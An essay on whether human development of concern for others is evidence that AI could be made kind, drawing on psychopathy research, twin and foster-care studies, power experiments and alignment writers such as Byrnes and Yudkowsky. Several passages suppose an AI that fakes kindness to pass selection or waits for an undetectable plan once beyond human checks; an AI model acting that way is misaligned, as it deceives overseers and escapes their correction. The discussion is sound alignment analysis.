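In the 1940s the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley argued that a lack of feeling behind an outwardly normal manner defines the psychopath, and that many psychopaths never commit a crime. His ideas influenced Robert Hare, whose Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is now the standard measure. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually count anyone who scores 30 or more out of 40 as a psychopath. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* describes two dimensions of the score. Researchers often treat one of them as the core of psychopathy, and it covers traits such as pathological lying, a grandiose sense of self-worth and a lack of empathy or remorse.

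Hare developed the checklist in prisons, so it also gives points for things like juvenile delinquency and breaking parole. Only eight items belong to the core. Someone with full marks on those eight and none on the rest would score 16, which is below the cutoff, so a cold, manipulative person who keeps a steady job and stays out of court doesn't count as a psychopath on this measure.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated the overall rate of psychopathy at 4.5 percent, though individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent. Studies that used Hare's checklist or its shorter version gave a rate of 1.2 percent, while the others, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4 percent. The rate was 1.9 percent in ordinary community samples, 8.1 percent among university students and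 12.9 percent among staff in three organisations, although the three staff samples included only 668 people. For comparison, 15.7 percent of male and 10.3 percent of female prisoners in Hare's North American samples scored at least 30 points on the checklist.

The 1.2 percent figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.7 percent. One of the samples behind it also excluded men with antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps heavily with psychopathy. But *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to 682 people and found low rates with all of them. Most research also suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with no natural gap at 30 points. About 1 percent is therefore a reasonable guess for how many people severely lack concern for others, but many more presumably lack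 it to a milder degree.

### Callous seven-year-olds

The first signs can appear in toddlers. Psychologists call low empathy, lack of guilt and shallow feeling in a child callous-unemotional traits. According to *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of work on early conduct problems, such behaviour at age 3 predicts later callous traits. In one study of low-income families, most children's conduct problems decreased between ages 2 and 4, while those of callous children increased.

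*Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) found that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in callousness between very callous children and other children. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers picked out pairs in which at least one twin was in roughly the most callous tenth, then compared how callous the other twin was in identical and fraternal pairs.

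The researchers then split the most antisocial children into those who were also callous and those who weren't. Among the callous children, genes explained about 81 percent of the difference between their behaviour and other children's, and growing up in the same home explained none of it. Among the rest, genes and the shared home each explained about 30 percent. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings to follow 8,958 twin pairs from the same project to the age of 16. The initial level of callousness was 76.5 percent heritable, but its change with age was only 43.6 percent heritable.

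Researchers have made less progress in finding the genes involved. Tubbs, Mallard and colleagues (2026), in *The Genetic Architecture of Self-Reported Psychopathy in Adults*, carried out the first large search of the whole genome for variants linked to psychopathy, in up to 10,558 people. Common variants together explained 12 to 14 percent of the differences in scores, which makes a single "empathy gene" very unlikely. The figure doesn't contradict the twin studies, because searches like this usually miss rare variants and adults' descriptions of themselves differ from teachers' ratings of children.

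Callousness may also have more than one cause. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, set out to test the common hypothesis that callous children with little anxiety are callous mainly because of their genes, while anxious ones have adapted to maltreatment or other adversity. If the hypothesis is right, a single figure for how often concern for others fails to develop would combine two different kinds of failure.

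### Praise for tidying up

The early twin results don't show that treatments aimed at parents would do less for callous children, because a kind of parenting that few families provide could still have a large effect. *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits* (2026) notes that some people interpreted the results that way.

Adoption studies can separate the two influences. The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 American children who joined their adoptive families at a median age of two days. Their biological mothers reported their own antisocial behaviour, such as serious lawbreaking. At 27 months, the children of the more antisocial biological mothers were somewhat more callous, according to their adoptive mothers. The effect did not extend to defiance or poor attention.

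When the children in the first 334 families were 18 months old, researchers had filmed each adoptive mother and child for three minutes while the child cleaned up, and counted the mother's remarks like "good job". Children who got more praise were less callous nine months later, even after the researchers adjusted for how callous they had been at 18 months. Praise also seemed to cancel the inherited risk. A child whose biological mother was one standard deviation more antisocial was about 0.24 standard deviations more callous if the adoptive mother praised little, but only 0.01 more callous if she praised a lot.

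These are small effects in two-year-olds, and the mothers were not randomly assigned to praise their children. Mothers who praise their children more probably differ from other mothers in many other ways. But the result is close to what a defender of premise 2 would hope for, because it suggests that extra reward from outside can make up for an unfavourable inheritance.

*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016) suggests one way the inheritance might work. Adopted children whose biological mothers were fearless tended to be more fearless themselves, and in turn became more callous. Positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this link. Perhaps a child who hardly minds a scolding learns little from it, but still likes praise and can learn from that.

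### Foster families in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial that would be hard to repeat, provides stronger evidence. It began in 2001 and recruited 136 children from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest. Researchers randomly assigned half to foster families, which they joined at an average age of 22 months, and half to the usual care. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* explains that the researchers did not interfere with later decisions about the usual-care group, and many of those children eventually moved to families too. This probably reduced the difference between the groups.

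Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, assessed 95 of the children when they were nearly 13. Those who had started life in institutions were more callous than 50 children who had never lived in one. Among boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned to usual care. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that, with boys and girls combined, average scores did not differ significantly between foster care and usual care, but children in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cutoff for high callousness. That ratio is bound to be imprecise in a group of 95, but this pattern would fit a treatment that mainly prevents severe cases.

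Foster parents' responsiveness to a boy's distress at 42 months statistically explained the effect on his callousness at 12, but their warmth did not. One possible interpretation is that comforting a boy when he is upset can teach him that people respond to distress, while warmth that doesn't depend on what he is feeling may teach him little. However, responsiveness was not randomly assigned among the foster parents.

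Early placement may matter as well. *Foster care promotes adaptive functioning in early adolescence* reports that, on a broad measure of how well the children were doing at 12, 56 percent of the foster care group functioned adequately, compared with 23 percent of the usual care group. Within the foster care group, 79 percent of children placed before 20 months functioned adequately, compared with 46 percent of those placed later. The same crude inborn drives therefore led to very different results depending on the care children received in their first two years.

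### Two damaged brains

Some people do not develop concern for others even in a good home. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was injured before they were 16 months old. The woman was run over by a car at 15 months, and the man had a tumour removed at three months. Both seemed to recover, and both grew up in stable middle-class homes with college-educated parents who devoted a lot of time to them. Their siblings turned out well.

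By the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and had no friends, and as a mother she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man also stole and lied, sometimes assaulted people, and did nothing for his child. Neither showed guilt. Both had normal intelligence, but when the researchers asked them about moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. People who suffer similar damage as adults usually behave badly in other ways, but they can still explain the social rules.

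The neurologists also gave the two patients a gambling task with several decks of cards. Some decks paid well at first but lost money over time. Most people gradually learn to avoid these decks, and their palms start to sweat slightly before they pick from one. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and never developed this warning response, although a sudden loud noise made them sweat normally. So at least some of their inborn reactions worked, but they could not learn to feel bad in advance.

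Two patients are a very small sample, but later work is consistent with their cases. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports on people with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, who judged 50 imaginary situations. Those injured before the age of five most often approved of selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured between 8 and 17 came next, and those injured as adults answered much like healthy people. The patients injured early in life were as willing as anyone to approve of a lie that would save others from harm. They seemed to know that other people's welfare mattered but gave it too little weight against their own interests. This part of the brain appears to matter much less for such judgements once a person has learned to care.

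However, brain damage explains hardly any ordinary psychopathy. One of the Iowa researchers says that a typical psychopath's brain looks entirely normal on a scan. The two patients were also atypical in being impulsive and almost childishly bad at hiding what they did. Studies of many people sometimes find subtle differences, but nobody has traced psychopathy to a specific location in the brain. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, published in January 2026, found that the thickness of the cortex varied less between regions in highly psychopathic men, with the biggest differences in a network involved in emotion. *Individual-level deviations from normative brain morphology in violence, psychosis, and psychopathy* (2025) found no link between checklist scores and unusual brain structure after correcting for the number of comparisons.

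### Empathy on request

Surprisingly, asking psychopaths to empathize can make their brain responses to another person's pain more typical. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched clips of hands touching, including some in which one hand hurt the other. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands. In the comparison group, watching pain activated many of the same regions as feeling it. This overlap was much weaker in the psychopaths. When the researchers showed the clips again and told everyone to try to feel what the person in the clip was feeling, most of the difference disappeared.

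*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* concludes that adults with psychopathy can work out what another person is feeling but don't do so unless told to. It also warns that inferring feelings from brain activity alone is somewhat speculative. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (2018) notes that participants in most earlier experiments only looked at pictures, so the results show that psychopaths don't respond normally, not that they can't. They may pay less attention or not want to respond.

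The evidence is mixed. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist. Those 37 had a fairly typical response when they imagined a painful accident happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to someone else. This study had many more participants than Meffert's, but it also used a different task. Meffert's participants watched two people interact, while Decety's imagined themselves or a stranger in a still picture. The safest conclusion is that instruction sometimes helps.

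Even if Meffert is right, sharing a feeling when told to is very different from wanting to help. Anna thought of the owner's panic without being asked. A person who can imagine that panic well, but only does so when prompted, would keep the wallet.

### A missing circuit or a usable lever

Critics of the argument from human kindness argue from these cases that concern for others must depend on particular brain circuits, which an AI would not have. The Iowa patients failed to develop concern despite normal intelligence, devoted parents and thousands of examples of decent behaviour. Many psychopaths lack it even though they understand other people well enough to manipulate them.

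The first half of this argument is hard to dispute. Intelligence and good examples do not guarantee care, so nobody should expect an AI to become kind merely by understanding people. The second half goes too far, because a function that depends on one circuit in a brain may depend on something quite different in a machine. Human language also depends on particular brain regions, and damage to them can leave a person unable to speak, but language models write fluently without them. Critics can answer that language models learned language because developers scored them directly on predicting it, and that nobody has a comparable score for whether a model cares about people or only appears to.

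Defenders draw the opposite lesson. If small inherited differences in what a child finds frightening or rewarding can lead to a callous adult, then inborn signals strongly influence learned values, and someone who controls the signals can influence the values too. This fits Byrnes's account, in which low arousal gives psychopaths unusually weak sympathy and approval rewards. Differences in the signals should also be able to produce unusually strong concern for others, and there is some sign that they do. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger. The donors' right amygdala, a region involved in responding to fear, was larger than in a comparison group and reacted more to frightened faces, roughly the reverse of what earlier studies had found in psychopathy.

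But much of the evidence shows how concern is lost, and something that concern depends on may not be enough to produce it. The brain damage cases are also weaker evidence for the role of reward signals than they first appear. The prefrontal cortex belongs to the part of the brain that learns, and the loud noise test suggests that inborn signals were still reaching that part. The injury seems to have changed how the brain learns from those signals. For an AI developer, this would mean that even a perfect copy of human reward signals could fail in a network that learns from them differently.

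The adoption study and the Bucharest trial are the defenders' best evidence, because in both, better care went with less callousness. The trial is especially convincing because it assigned children to foster care at random. But the foster parents were giving attention to children who already had human inborn reactions, including the ability to be soothed. The trial shows that the environment can reduce callousness in such children. It leaves open how much of that inborn makeup an AI would need before similar attention had any effect.

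### One in a hundred, many times over

Suppose a developer did reproduce the human process exactly. Its reliability would depend on how many minds it produced. If each turns out badly with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n turn out well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.2 percent of minds fail to develop concern for others, the probability that ten minds all develop it is 0.988¹⁰, or about 0.89. For a hundred minds, the probability is about 0.30.

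| Failure rate for one mind | All of 10 turn out well | All of 100 turn out well |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Hare's checklist) | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 4.5% (all tests combined) | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.99 |

To be 99 percent sure that all of a hundred minds are good, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, less than a hundredth of the human rate by the checklist's strict standard. Human development is therefore much too unreliable a process for this purpose, although it is reliable enough for human societies, because callous people are a small minority. Among a hundred people at the 1.2 percent rate, the chance of having more than five psychopaths is under 0.2 percent, and the rest can warn each other, call the police or vote them out.

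Unlike people, copies of one AI all have the same weights, so whatever training did to the motives of one, it did to all of them. If a developer trains a single model with a 1.2 percent chance of failure and runs a million copies, there is a 98.8 percent chance that every copy is fine and a 1.2 percent chance that none is. The expected share of bad minds is the same as with people, but if the training fails, there are no good copies to restrain the bad ones.

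Whether it is safer to copy one model or train many separately depends on how the harm happens. If one callous AI could do irreparable damage by itself, copying is much safer. At a 1.2 percent failure rate, the chance of having no callous AI is 98.8 percent with a single model and about 30 percent with a hundred separately trained ones. If well-behaved AIs could stop a bad one, it would be safer to train them separately. In practice, the two options are less different than this. Companies train different models on much of the same text with similar methods, so their failures are probably correlated, and two copies of the same model can behave differently in different situations. One clear advantage of copying is that a developer who finds a flaw in one copy knows the others have it too. The 1.2 percent figure comes from people, so an AI's failure rate could be far lower or far higher.

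### What ten bits can buy

Variation among people can also support optimism. Picking the most caring person in a thousand takes only ten bits, which Pope reads as a sign that ordinary development leaves room for improvement. That much seems right, since evolution did not select for maximum kindness and some people, such as the kidney donors Marsh studied, are unusually caring.

If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of a thousand people would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Returns diminish after that. Twenty bits of information, enough to pick the most caring of a million, would reach only about 4.9.

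Choosing one adult out of a thousand takes about ten bits of selection, but it is hard to tell which one cares most. With an imperfect test, the expected gain is proportional to the correlation between test scores and real caring. If the correlation were 0.3, the top scorer would on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, kinder than roughly five people in six, which is good but not remarkable.

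It could easily be worse than that. At the 1.2 percent rate, a thousand people would include about a dozen psychopaths, and Hare's checklist includes superficial charm, lying and manipulation. If even two or three of the dozen could fake kindness flawlessly, choosing the person who seems kindest might well mean choosing one of them. Choosing an AI the same way might select one that, like Dev, is only afraid of being caught. Selecting harder on the same test would favour convincing fakers more.

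Selecting the kindest person out of a thousand also doesn't explain why she is kind. Her kindness may come from hundreds of genetic variants and some lucky accidents in childhood, and a developer who found her still wouldn't know how to train an AI like her. This matters less with AI, because a company could select one model out of a thousand and run a million copies of it, whereas a society can't replace everyone with its kindest member. Pope's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for people, if the test is sound. A sound test would have to include situations that people rarely face, since someone can be the kindest of a thousand among friends and neighbours without anybody having seen how they treat people who are completely in their power.

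## Strangers, large numbers and unequal power

Premise 3 is that human care is robust, but most care develops among a few people who meet often and can retaliate against each other. A fair test has to include how people treat outsiders, groups too large to picture, and people and animals who can't retaliate.

### Insiders and outsiders

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with those they regarded as members of their own group (the in-group) than with everyone else (the out-group), by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person dealing with an in-group member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an out-group member about 59 percent of the time.

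The gap was only 0.19 in situations like the dictator game, where the recipient can't respond. It was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player does best by contributing nothing but everyone does better if all contribute. So people seem to favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return, which is closer to Ben's reason for returning his mechanic's wallet than to Anna's. The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* calls it unclear how much of the favouritism comes from caring more about insiders and how much from expecting them to cooperate. If it comes mostly from expectations, people care about insiders and outsiders more equally than their behaviour suggests, but they also care less overall, because less of the cooperation among insiders comes from care.

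Balliet and his co-authors also concluded that people discriminate by giving insiders extra help, not out of a wish to harm outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but some of these groups were created just for an experiment and had no history of war or conquest.

### Seeing someone as less than human

In 2015 Nour Kteily and colleagues showed Americans the familiar drawing of an ape straightening up into a modern human and asked them to place various groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people put Muslims more than ten points below Americans. Those who gave Arabs lower ratings were more likely to support harsh measures such as torture, even after the researchers allowed for ordinary dislike.

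Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske reported in 2006 that part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which is usually active when people think about others, responded much less to photographs of homeless people and drug addicts. Byrnes guesses that this region is one of the places where the brain detects other people's feelings. In a later experiment, the response increased when Harris and Fiske asked students whether the person pictured would like a certain vegetable. The samples were small, and blood flow in one region can't show whether somebody regards another person as human. But the result is similar to what Meffert found when she told psychopaths to empathize.

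In Byrnes's account, sympathy could fail in several ways. You might not think about a person at all, or you might think of them as a sort of machine, so that the person signal never comes on. You might see them as an enemy, as too unimportant to matter, or as all right when they are not. If *Social drives 1* is right that each of these failures can bring the same relief as looking away, the drive that produces care also encourages people to find excuses not to care.

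The distinction between seeing someone as a thing and seeing them as an enemy helps answer an objection to research on dehumanisation. The psychologist Harriet Over argued in 2021 that people who commit atrocities often treat their victims in ways that make sense only if the victims are human. Nazi propagandists, for example, called Jews vermin but also accused them of a cunning conspiracy. In 2017 Tage Rai and colleagues found that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not as a moral punishment. So getting people to see each other as fully human might reduce callous exploitation but do little about hatred.

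### One child or eight

In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May received far less attention. Some psychologists attribute such cases to compassion fade, a decline in feeling and giving as the number of victims rises.

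Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) suggested in *Compassion Fade* that compassion might start to decline with the second victim. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child gave 24.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two gave 21.5. The difference is statistically significant only if one rules out in advance that two children might attract larger donations. When the money was imaginary, the gap was larger, with averages of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two.

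*Helping one or helping many* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) describes demonstrations of compassion fade as common, but some larger studies have not found it. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022), 1,177 Americans saw either one child from Darfur or eight. People felt more compassion for the eight, and the amounts they said they would donate did not differ significantly. The result is more convincing because Västfjäll and Slovic co-wrote the paper and it goes against their earlier work. In *Compassion for all*, Meier found that real crowdfunding projects raised more money when the group of victims seemed larger.

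A related finding, the identifiable-victim effect, has replicated less well. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to a named child than to victims described by statistics. Maier and colleagues repeated and extended the study, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records their attempt as a failure, with an estimated effect of zero to three decimal places. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect also failed to hold up in field experiments. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) ran five studies with 7,996 people and found that a picture or a personal story generally aroused stronger feelings without increasing donations, though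 all the donations were hypothetical.

Their last study suggests that the real problem is that compassion grows far too slowly as the number of victims rises, not that it reliably shrinks. People who imagined buying Christmas presents for poor children offered an average of $39 for a kindergarten with 20 such children and $75 for one with 200, and the difference could easily have been chance. When the researchers first asked what people would give to a single unit of one or five children, the averages for the two kindergartens were $63 and $204, though a few very large offers inflated the second figure. People can correct for this if something makes them do the multiplication. An AI with human sympathy and power over millions of people would need the same correction, since it might otherwise feel hardly more for a million victims than for a dozen.

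### Leaders with more followers

The most direct experiment on power is in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues. They randomly appointed 162 Swiss business students as leaders, who each made one decision about real money. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points by cutting the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 extra points and cut their followers' combined pay by 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that took money from followers.

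| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In a second study, students first voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent endorsed taking the extra money. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders and told them the result of the vote. Each leader began with one follower. Some later gained two more followers, and then access to the greedier fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking the money, 47 percent never took it in the later rounds if their power stayed the same, compared with 19 percent if they gained power.

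Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. This effect was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low levels. Mead et al. (2018) stress that not everyone misuses power, and suspect that it corrupts some people by making them feel entitled to special treatment.

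These effects are large, but "power" here covers several things. Taking 50 points cost a single follower 60, but it cost each of three followers only 20, so a leader with more followers did less harm to each. The fourth option tripled the possible gain, and some people who refuse a small temptation will accept a larger one. The followers were powerless in every condition, since even a leader with one follower had complete control over the money. The experiment therefore shows that people take more when there is more to take and more people to take it from. It doesn't compare leaders who can be punished with leaders who can't, although the evidence from diplomats' parking tickets comes close to that comparison.

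### A king with two countries

Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries under very different constraints. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who needed a minister's signature for official acts, and during his reign parliament restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. From 1885 he was the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa that he never visited. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to collect wild rubber, and took women hostage until the men delivered it. Soldiers cut the hands off corpses, and sometimes off living people, to prove that they had not wasted cartridges. Estimates of the deaths, many from hunger and disease, range from about a million to more than ten million because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

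In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement published a report on the abuses. A commission that Leopold himself had appointed confirmed much of it, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908.

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used Leopold to argue that institutions explain more about how rulers behave than character does. Comparing Leopold's conduct in Belgium and the Congo rules out differences in genes and upbringing, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of power. Leopold saw Belgians as his own people and Africans as inferior, which also affected how he treated them. He had also spent years looking for a colony to profit from, and people who seek power over others may be worse than average. Bendahan's group avoided this selection problem by appointing leaders at random, but their leaders could take only a few dollars. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a fairly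 good case that many people treat others worse when nobody can stop them.

### Beef, nuts and dogs

Animals can't vote, testify or organise a revolt, so how people treat them depends largely on how much people care about them. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, and raise most of them on crowded industrial farms, although few people who eat the meat want animals to suffer.

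In 2010 Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave people a snack of either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and assigned a cow a lower moral status. Byrnes's account predicts this sort of excuse.

But many of the same people love their dogs, which are no better able to retaliate. In 2021 Matti Wilks and colleagues asked children and adults whom they would save in an emergency. Children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one human, while almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs. So many people may learn to care less about animals as they grow up.

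### Rough equals

A critic commenting on Turner and Pope's 2022 post on humans as evidence about alignment objected that people are kind among rough equals, and that this is little evidence of how a being far stronger than everyone else would behave. Thomas Hobbes described this equality in 1651, observing that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. Even a tyrant is vulnerable while asleep. A sufficiently powerful AI might have no such weakness, and no human has ever been in that position.

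In one version of this objection, people are kind because they calculate that cruelty would be risky. Batson's sealed envelopes and the wallets with keys suggest that this isn't the complete explanation. In the other version, rough equality explains why kind drives evolved. This version need not be a problem, because a drive can outlast the conditions that favoured it. For example, people evolved to like sugar when it was scarce, and they still like it when they have plenty.

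A drive could, however, have a built-in sensitivity to power. In Byrnes's account, the weight *w* on another person's feelings depends on how important that person seems. If importance depends mostly on what someone can do to you, *w* would shrink as you became more powerful, and a being that nobody could affect might feel almost nothing for anyone. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues in which more powerful people showed less compassion for someone else's suffering.

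One reply is that some people do care about much weaker beings. Parents have almost total power over a baby, and most of them look after it even when that means getting up at night. Natural selection would strongly favour this, but adoptive parents do it too, and so do parents of severely disabled children who will never be able to repay them. A baby can matter enormously to someone it can't harm, so care doesn't require equality or depend on threat. These cases don't show that such care is common outside families, and the treatment of animals in industrial farms suggests that it isn't.

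The other reply is the comparison with flight, which is a better argument than it may look because the aerodynamics that small birds share with large aircraft also explains why a bird can't simply be enlarged. Doubling every dimension of a bird makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Each square metre of wing then supports twice the weight, so the bird has to fly about 41 percent faster to stay up, and its muscles and bones would have to change as well. Engineers can work this out because they understand lift. Nobody has comparable equations for care, so nobody knows what would have to change in a mind with a million times a person's power. The comparison is a good reason to study how care works, but not to expect an enlarged version of human care to work unmodified.

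### The chance of getting caught

Byrnes wavered for a long time over whether this problem is real. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents his two views as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts with Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A much more intelligent being could make plans that were practically impossible to discover, and then nothing would deter it. If it craved admiration, it could also brainwash people into adoring it. On this view, approval reward leads people of similar power to cooperate because they can catch and shame each other, but it can't be expected to make a vastly superior AI treat people well.

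The optimist answers that approval reward also makes people proud of their own character, and this pride doesn't depend on an actual audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into approving of them, because it doesn't exist.

The pessimist doubts that pride can last without reminders from the real world, since people start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". The optimist adds that even if people need occasional reminders, researchers might find out why and design an AI that doesn't need them.

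Lee is a weak example. He had to win elections and attract foreign investors, so his power had real limits. His government also held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh without trial for 23 years. Leopold is also a problem for the argument about pride. He presented his rule in the Congo as a campaign against slave traders. Whether or not he believed it, his example shows how easily a powerful person can be proud of the wrong thing when the people who know better can't contradict him.

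The optimist's last argument is more persuasive. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows it will annoy them. If he mainly feared disapproval, public disagreement should bother him more than getting caught in such a lie. He seems to fear failing to be the honest and accurate person he takes pride in being. The optimist concedes that fear of getting caught would be dangerous as an AI's only restraint, because the AI would wait until it had a very good plan.

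Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, "but it's not automatic". He thinks it matters how a person comes to value honesty. Someone who learns it by winning approval may learn only to seem honest, because approval depends on how they come across. He has more hope for someone who hates being confused, loves understanding things, and gradually becomes proud of sharing that understanding. He recognises that this describes himself.

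One man's introspection is weak evidence, but some experiments address the question. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues in which people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly when given power. Moral identity is how central being moral is to someone's self-image, which is close to what Byrnes means by pride. In Bendahan's own study, though, having an honest personality didn't protect people from the effects of gaining power. Perhaps describing yourself as honest on a questionnaire differs from building your self-image around honesty. Until an experiment measures both, the evidence that pride is a safeguard is only suggestive.

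### How concern widened

Defenders of premise 3 can also appeal to history. Many people now believe that slavery is monstrous, that foreigners have rights and that tormenting animals is wrong, all of which were minority views for most of recorded history. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning tends to widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare a person takes into account. Once people give each other reasons for their conduct, they find it hard to explain why a stranger's pain should count for less than their own.

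The British campaign against slavery is probably the best example of concern for strangers. In 1787 a small committee, mostly of Quakers, began collecting and publishing testimony about the slave trade. Within five years, hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions, though almost none of them had ever met an enslaved person. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and the navy spent decades intercepting slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for 60 years, which is hard to explain as disguised self-interest.

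The campaign depended on ordinary sympathy. Its emblem showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", an appeal that could only move people who already cared about brothers. But sympathy had existed throughout the centuries of slavery without ending it. The campaigners added evidence, arguments and organisation, and Parliament passed laws that also bound people who felt no sympathy. Even then, the 1833 act that abolished slavery in most of the empire paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

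Some of the widening of concern had little to do with kindness. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by force, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery had become too dangerous to keep. Workers and women won the vote partly through strikes and protests. Where concern followed power, the history supports the critic's claim that people are kind to those who can make trouble for them.

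Animals are a clearer test of concern for the powerless, since they can't pressure people into treating them better. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union has banned the barest cages for hens since 2012, so argument can win even the powerless some protection. But the number of land animals that people kill for food each year has risen roughly tenfold over the past 60 years, because wider concern for animals has so far had less influence than demand for cheap chicken.

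People can also come to care about fewer others. Germany gave Jews full legal equality in 1871, and 70 years later the German state was murdering them by the million. The people who did this had much the same inborn drives as their grandparents, and most had grown up in ordinary families. The changes were mainly in what they were told and what the state allowed or ordered. Humans seem able to care about almost anyone, but how widely they do so depends heavily on arguments and institutions. An AI strong enough to ignore every institution would have to rely on arguments without that institutional support.

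## Whether kindness depended on accidents of human evolution

Human concern for others, however robust, developed in primates that lived in small groups, needed allies and raised helpless young. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that kindness depended on the details of that history. If they are right, a mind that developed differently probably wouldn't be kind, and premise 4 would fail even if the other three premises held.

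### A lever without its machine

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) takes its name from an old science fiction show in which a captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship fly straight through asteroids. He carries it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake when they propose to produce a kind AI by giving it loving parents. They notice the parents' affection because it varies from home to home, but overlook the machinery inside the child because nearly every child has it.

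Yudkowsky supports this by noting that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect cold and connect it to hair growth. Someone who sees the coat appear may credit the weather and forget the genes. Similarly, a child who returns kindness for kindness needs inborn machinery that responds to kindness. Yudkowsky gives the example of trying to raise a fish as a Mormon, which would fail because the fish lacks the machinery to respond to that upbringing.

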